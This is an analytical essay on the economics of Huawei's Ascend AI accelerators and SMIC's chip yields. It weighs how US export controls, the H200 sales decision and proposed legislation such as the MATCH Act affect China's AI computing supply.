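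The claim is easier to believe if "profitable" includes fixed costs such as chip design, software and sales staff. Suppose Huawei gets 3,000 Ascend wafers a month and uses them all for 910Cs. At a 20% yield, it would finish 216,000 accelerators a year and earn $1.9 billion before fixed costs. At 40%, it would finish 432,000 and earn $4.3 billion. If fixed costs were $3 billion, doubling the yield would turn a loss into a profit. Nearly four-fifths of the gain would come from selling more accelerators, and the rest from making each one more cheaply. Huawei's plans fit this explanation. Tsai and Li report that it intended to double Ascend production from 200,000 units in 2024 to 400,000 in 2025.

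The claim would also make sense if it referred to SMIC's production line and Huawei paid only for working dies. If Huawei paid $500 per working die and each wafer cost SMIC $12,000 to manufacture (both figures are invented), SMIC would lose $4,000 per wafer at a 20% yield and make $4,000 at 40%.

The newspaper's sources may be right that Ascend had become profitable, but that doesn't show that SMIC's yield was 40%. Huawei could have reached a profit in early 2025 by using up its stock of TSMC-made dies, whatever SMIC's yield was. It reportedly spent about $500 million on wafers that produced at least 2 million of these dies, or no more than $250 per die. The two in a 910C would cost at most $670 after packaging losses, compared with $2,500 for two SMIC dies at a 20% yield.

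### What SMIC's accounts can show

SMIC's gross margin rose from 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025 to 29.9% in the third quarter of 2026. Better yields may have helped, but SMIC credited the latest rise to fuller factories and a change in product mix, 凤凰网 reports. In the previous quarter, higher prices contributed more than product mix, according to the earnings call in Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Price hikes lift GPM, depreciation still a drag* (2026).

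Full factories have a large effect on costs because SMIC's equipment costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Depreciation and amortisation made up about 42% of the cost of sales in the third quarter. On the call, SMIC said it expected depreciation of nearly $5.0 billion for 2026. Each extra wafer lowers the average cost per wafer, even if the yield on Ascend dies doesn't change.

Ascend's yield might not affect SMIC's margin. If Huawei pays by the wafer, Huawei bears the cost of the bad dies. SMIC does report its sales in wafers, but its terms with Huawei are secret. Ascend is probably also too small a share of SMIC's business to have a noticeable effect on its margin. At 5,000 wafers a month and $15,000 per wafer, Ascend would account for about 7% of SMIC's third-quarter revenue.

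The detailed accounts don't separate out advanced chips either. The half-year report from SMIC (中芯国际), *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), treats the whole company as one segment and gives the results of its main subsidiaries only as a combined total. It lists seven research projects, the most advanced of which is a 28nm process, and gives little indication that SMIC makes 7nm chips.

### Costs that someone else may be paying

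According to DW, the Chinese government has given domestic chipmakers "huge subsidies, tax breaks and other cost savings". The grants in SMIC's accounts are fairly modest, adding 1.05 billion yuan (about $150 million) to profit in the first half of 2026, equal to 2.7% of revenue. Even if SMIC had spent all of that money on making 5,000 Ascend wafers a month, the subsidy would have been $5,000 per wafer. Without it, the silicon in a 910C would cost about $830 more at a 20% yield.

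Cheap capital could be worth more to SMIC than the grants. Outside shareholders in its subsidiaries were entitled to about 34% of SMIC's third-quarter profit. In the recent buyout of one Beijing subsidiary's outside shareholders, the sellers were the national chip fund and four Beijing investment companies. A state fund may accept a lower return than a private investor would, which would also be a subsidy but wouldn't appear in the accounts as a grant.

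Huawei also has costs that the wafer price doesn't include. Patel and colleagues estimate that it has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, partly for its own factories and partly to copy. Spread over five years and 800,000 accelerators a year, that would be $2,250 per accelerator, almost as much as the silicon in a 910C at a 20% yield. Ascend shouldn't bear all of that cost, since those factories could make other chips and aren't known to produce Ascends in volume. But the Ascend programme could still lose money even if each 910C looks profitable by itself.

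### When high cost limits output

Chinese buyers have so far been willing to pay. ByteDance planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Ascends in 2026 after supplies of Nvidia's H20 stopped and use of ByteDance's AI services surged, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend AI* (2025). The Information reported a 20% price rise for the 950PR. On a 50,000-yuan chip, that is more than $1,100, enough to pay for both compute dies at a 38% yield.

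Manufacturing costs would matter more if Huawei faced stronger competition. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000, with 6.75 times the peak arithmetic performance of a 950. To match it on arithmetic per dollar, Huawei would have to sell the 950PR for about $5,900. Huawei could probably still cover its manufacturing costs at that price, but poor yield would take a larger share of its margin.

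Phones compete with Ascend for wafers even when accelerators are profitable. At a 20% yield and the prices above, an N+2 wafer makes six working 910Cs, which bring in about $68,000 after the cost of memory and packaging. The same wafer could supply processors for about 275 phones at a 60% yield. Huawei would do better with phones if each one earned more than about $250 before the cost of its processor, which is plausible for an expensive model. At a 40% Ascend yield, each phone would have to earn about $490. A better Ascend yield therefore gives Huawei a commercial reason to move wafers from phones to Ascend, provided it has memory for the extra dies.

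The state can override that choice or cover the losses. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, said of SMIC's 5nm plans in 2024, "If money is no object, then it might happen", as Tom's Hardware reported. But money can't fully make up for a low yield. A million working 910Cs would take about 13,900 wafers a month at a 20% yield and 6,900 at 40%. Beijing can easily afford the extra wafers, but SMIC needs enough lithography, etching and inspection machines to make them, and export controls stop it from buying many of those.

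## What the estimates show about export controls

Supporters and critics of export controls both cite Huawei's output as evidence. Chris McGuire thinks Huawei's low output shows that the controls work. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, thinks controls can slow China but not stop it, and that Washington's loopholes and weak enforcement have removed much of their effect. Nvidia and some US officials have argued that Huawei's progress justifies selling American chips to China. Others, including Chinese commentators and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, expect China to replace foreign technology despite the controls, or faster because of them.

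Analysts disagree partly about how many chips Huawei can make, but more about what China would have done without export controls, which yield and output figures cannot show.

### How each side uses yield and volume

McGuire relies on volume and chip performance rather than yield. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many accelerators by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. In late 2025, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected the gap to reach 17 times in the second half of 2027. He concludes that Huawei is "evidence that the controls are working".

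He also argues that China's shortage will get worse. The computing power needed to train a leading AI model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, while even in his aggressive scenario, Huawei adds roughly the same amount of computing power each year.

Yield matters more to Allen. He attributes SMIC's 20% yield partly to missing American inspection tools, which suggests that the tool controls were working. But he expected the yield to rise, because Huawei had arranged for SMIC to get such tools from other Chinese factories. His calculations also show that low yield doesn't have to mean low volume. If SMIC reached its target of 50,000 7nm wafers a month and used them all for Ascend, a 20% yield would still give 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 4.8 million 910Cs a year before packaging losses. Allen thinks SMIC is unlikely to give Ascend all its wafers.

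He mainly criticises how Washington ran the controls. In October 2022, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. They didn't realise that Nvidia could blow fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections to other chips without reducing their processing power. Nvidia sold the result legally in China as the A800. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but took until October 2023 to fix it. Nvidia's sales to China over those 12 months exceeded $9 billion, though this includes chips with little use in AI.

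Allen regards aggressive rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement as the worst option, because they bring the United States nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and little of the benefit. In early 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees to enforce controls on all American goods with both civilian and military uses.

Nvidia's argument against the controls depends on Huawei producing chips in high volume. If Huawei can supply Chinese buyers, the controls cost American companies revenue without depriving China of much. They also give Huawei customers whose money and software work will improve Ascend. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they pushed Chinese companies to develop faster.

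ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said much the same about chipmaking equipment in October 2026, arguing that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Xiang Ligang, who heads a research institute in Beijing, told Ma that domestic substitution was "an unstoppable trend" whether Washington tightened or eased its controls. If so, Washington has no reason to ease them, because looser controls wouldn't slow substitution and stricter ones might at least make it more expensive. Dassen's claim that controls speed up substitution would be an argument against them.

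### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. McGuire describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for export to China. It has over six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell there.

According to McGuire, one reason for the decision was concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. Officials had reportedly estimated that Huawei could make a "few million" 910Cs in 2026. Six months earlier, the Commerce Department had put its 2025 capacity at no more than 200,000 Ascends. Even 2 million would be a tenfold increase in one year.

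SMIC could conceivably supply the dies for 2 million 910Cs. At a 20% die yield and a 75% packaging yield, doing so would take about 28,000 wafers a month, a little over half of SMIC's target capacity. Memory is a much bigger problem. Huawei would need about 21 million HBM stacks, and China bought only about 13 million before the HBM controls took effect. The administration doesn't appear to have published its assumptions, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered memory.

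McGuire's main objection was that H200 sales would give China far more computing power than Huawei could. He calculated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China could not make that much computing power itself in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's forecast supports the comparison with Huawei. An H200 has about the same peak arithmetic rate as an H100, so 3 million of them would be more than three times the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the H200s would let each company build a data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire names as the largest then operating.

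But the figure of 3 million chips was a very generous assumption. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would have cost $90 billion. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend $5.6 billion on Ascends in 2026.

Actual sales were far lower than the 750,000 chips a quarter in McGuire's scenario. In January 2026, Nvidia reportedly required Chinese customers to pay for H200s in full upfront, which the Global Times criticised. According to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter it reported in November. At the same assumed price, that is about 80,000 chips.

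On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China, although the US government had not withdrawn its approval. Nvidia's forecasts no longer include any revenue from these products, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

The H200 decision was therefore a poor test of either side's predictions. China never received the millions of chips McGuire feared, and Nvidia never sold enough to take much business from Huawei. The limited evidence suggests that American chips added to Huawei's rather than replacing them. Huawei said in September that it couldn't make enough accelerators to meet demand, in the same quarter that Nvidia was selling licensed chips. Official sales figures also exclude smuggled chips. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he now believes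 smugglers are diverting computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

Congress turned against chip sales in late 2026 for reasons largely unrelated to Huawei's output. Stanciuc writes that a bill to tighten equipment controls gained support after reports linked Huang to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang says he doesn't believe she is a Chinese asset.

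### What low yield and high output can show

Most of the loss behind SMIC's 20% yield comes from the size of the die, so the yield doesn't directly measure what the export controls have achieved. SMIC loses 80 of every 100 dies, and TSMC would have lost about 51 of every 100 dies this big in 2020. At most 29 of SMIC's 80 losses therefore reflect its disadvantages compared with TSMC.

Export controls caused some of those 29 by keeping inspection tools from SMIC, though the lack of EUV probably explains few of them on N+2. Inexperience also caused some, and would have done so without the controls. But SMIC would have learned faster if it could have bought enough equipment to process more wafers.

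A rise in yield is just as hard to interpret. Engineers normally improve a new process for years, so a move from 20% to 40% wouldn't by itself show that the controls were weakening. The transfer of American tools to SMIC in early 2025 could have provided a better test. If the yield on the same die had jumped within a few months of installation, the tool shortage would be the likely cause of the earlier losses, but nobody has published reliable figures from before and after.

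High output can lead to the opposite error, overestimating what Chinese factories can make. Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators in 2025, but largely from dies that TSMC had made and memory that Samsung had sold before the HBM controls. That output reflects gaps in enforcement more than Chinese manufacturing capacity. Projecting Huawei's future production from it would treat a limited stockpile as a continuing supply.

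Memory seems to be limiting Huawei's output in 2026 more than compute dies are, so low output doesn't prove that SMIC is struggling either. McGuire's other possible sign of trouble at SMIC, the drop in processing power from the 910C to the 950, may not last. He expected Huawei to have nothing better than the H200 until late 2027, but the Ascend 960DT, now due in early 2027, should roughly match it. If Huawei ships the 960DT in large numbers by then, the weaker chips of 2026 will look more like a temporary setback than a lasting limit.

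### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the export controls would require knowing how much AI computing power China has and how much it would have had without them. Production data allows an estimate of only the first.

Allen thinks it plausible that without export controls Chinese companies would already have overtaken American ones in developing leading AI models, and that Ascend would be widely used. He compares Ascend with Huawei's phones, which looked ready to overtake the iPhone in China before the 2020 controls. His view is an informed judgement rather than a calculation, and it is hard to check.

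Without export controls, SMIC's yield might not have mattered, because Huawei would presumably have stayed at TSMC and moved to newer processes. The fair comparison for SMIC's present yield is then TSMC's yield on a 5nm or 3nm chip, rather than a somewhat better yield at SMIC. TSMC made at least 2 million dies for Huawei through an intermediary, and Huawei could have ordered more and better dies if it had been able to buy openly.

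Without the controls, Huawei might still have sold fewer accelerators, because its customers could have bought Nvidia's. McGuire says China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese buyers received 20% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, they would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about five times Huawei's entire output. That share may be too high, since American demand has grown so much, but even 5% would provide more computing power than everything Huawei makes.

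The export controls have probably reduced the computing power China can legally buy, even if they have increased Huawei's sales. Arguments about whether the controls "work" often confuse these two results. If Huawei grew large, the controls would have failed someone who wants Nvidia to keep its customers, but not necessarily someone who wants China to have less computing power overall.

This comparison overstates the reduction, because Chinese companies also use chips that aren't counted in either company's sales to China. Some are smuggled, and Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

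Less computing power also doesn't translate directly into worse AI. McGuire says DeepSeek has repeatedly named a lack of computing power as its biggest constraint. But Allen thought in early 2025 that the United States could expect a lead of no more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally in China until October 2023. Allen therefore attributes DeepSeek's success partly to that loophole and doesn't treat it as proof that controls can't work.

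### Which control acts on which step

The controls affect different stages of production, so a better yield at SMIC would weaken some of them much more than others.

| Control | What it limits | Effect of a better die yield at SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| EUV ban | Density of transistors and ease of patterning | SMIC wastes fewer wafers, but its transistors get no denser |
| DUV machine sales | Growth in the number of wafers | Each accelerator takes fewer wafers |
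| Parts and servicing | Running time and precision of existing machines | Makes up for some lost wafers, unless poor maintenance lowers yield again |
| Inspection and metrology tools | How quickly engineers find defects | The control has lost some of its force, or SMIC has learned to manage without the tools |
| Foundry access | Huawei's ability to use TSMC | Huawei loses less by using SMIC instead |
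| HBM | Number of finished accelerators | Almost none while memory is scarcer than dies |

If an export control halved SMIC's wafer output, a rise in Ascend's yield from 20% to 40% would leave Huawei with as many good Ascend dies as before. Phone processor output couldn't recover this way, because its yield is already estimated at 50 to 70% and can't double. Limits on DUV machines may therefore reduce Huawei's phone output more than its accelerator output, especially if the government gives Ascend priority.

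Servicing matters because lithography machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts. Breakdowns reduce the number of wafers SMIC can process, and even slight misalignment can ruin wafers. If SMIC allocated 5,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 950 and lost a fifth of them to breakdowns, the yield it would need to match Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's memory supply would rise from 31% to 39%. If the remaining machines also became less precise, the actual yield would probably fall.

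The HBM controls currently limit Ascend output the most, but Epoch AI expects that to change. It estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three-fold to nine-fold. In Epoch AI's model, even smuggling ten times as much usable HBM as China makes in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

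The EUV ban accounts for part of that second gap, because it keeps SMIC's transistor density at about half of TSMC's. A better yield would let Huawei make more chips or larger ones, but each square millimetre of silicon would still provide less computing power than TSMC's. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

### Proposals on DUV machines, parts and servicing

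The Netherlands restricted some DUV models in 2023, and Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July of that year. These rules left gaps. For example, ASML could still sell NXT:1980 machines to some SMIC plants in September 2025.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, is meant to close those gaps. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc. The bill covers immersion DUV machines, which use water between the lens and the wafer, and support for machines already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

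Limits on servicing chipmaking tools could affect Ascend sooner than limits on selling them. SMIC already has many lithography machines, so a sales ban would mainly slow its growth, whereas losing ASML's support could reduce its current production. Negotiators have weakened the servicing rules, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The effect would depend on how often the Commerce Department granted permission.

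In July, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced AI chips after export. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported that this was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package.

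The MATCH Act's place in it soon looked less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego called the act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December. None of the three bills had become law by then.

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington's claim to decide what Dutch companies may export. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", and trade minister Sjoerdsma planned to travel to Washington that week to try to stop the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The bill could also affect the Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

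China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026. The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That gives ASML a financial reason to oppose the bill whether or not Dassen is right about Chinese competitors.

Those competitors are still behind in lithography. Ma reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) showed a model of a new DUV machine in November and said its equipment had helped chipmakers produce more than 10 million wafers. But the new machine is dry, so its numerical aperture can't exceed 1, and the Rayleigh criterion limits it to a pitch of about 97 nm in a single exposure. SMIC's N+3 process has metal layers with a pitch of around 80 nm, which immersion machines can print in one exposure but SMEE's can't. SMIC could use dry machines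 for the coarsest layers and save its ASML machines for the rest, but dry machines can't replace immersion machines on the layers that limit density.

### Replies and evidence that could settle the dispute

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia doesn't show what the export controls achieved, since Huawei might have trailed Nvidia without them. McGuire's best reply is that the US government had to decide whether to sell H200s to China, and that decision depended on how much computing power China could make for itself. His conclusion holds even if he has underestimated Huawei's output by half. It would be hard to defend if Huawei shipped several million accelerators in 2027 with dies from SMIC and memory from Chinese factories. A rise in Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's would also count against him, because he expects that share to fall.

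Allen's position is harder to refute, because "slowed but not stopped" fits almost any outcome, but it can be tested where he blames particular loopholes. If Huawei's output kept growing just as fast after it used up its TSMC dies and foreign memory, those loopholes would have mattered less than he thinks. If SMIC's yield stayed near 20% for years after it received the American tools, the shortage of tools was probably not the main problem. His prediction in early 2025 that China would have millions of Ascends within a year or two has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and 2026 total 2.3 million, although half of the 2026 chips probably have no HBM.

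A country short of chips will buy both American and Chinese ones, which weakens Nvidia's case for selling to China. Nvidia's supporters can reply that the benefit comes later, because developers who use its chips write their software for CUDA and have less reason to improve Huawei's alternative, CANN. Google's experience gives this some support, since Allen notes that it needed two to three years to get substantial results from moving its AI work from Nvidia's chips to its own. Nvidia's case would be much stronger if Chinese companies had cut their Ascend orders when H200s became available, or moved engineers away from CANN. The company may no longer be making that case. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused it of spending $5 million to fight his earlier bill to restrict chip sales, and asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?"

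Beijing had ordered government agencies to replace foreign technology before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, so people who say export controls speed up substitution have to explain why China was already pursuing it. Dassen could answer that controls do something a government order can't, because a factory that can no longer buy from ASML has to try Chinese machines. If so, Chinese toolmakers should be gaining market share fastest where the controls are strictest. So far, their share is lowest in lithography and metrology, two of the areas where the controls matter most. That may only mean that these machines are the hardest to build, so changes in market share over the next few years will be more informative than the current level. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to be more than 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. China could reach that target mostly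 with older chips, so a Chinese immersion machine making Ascend dies in volume at SMIC would be much stronger evidence.
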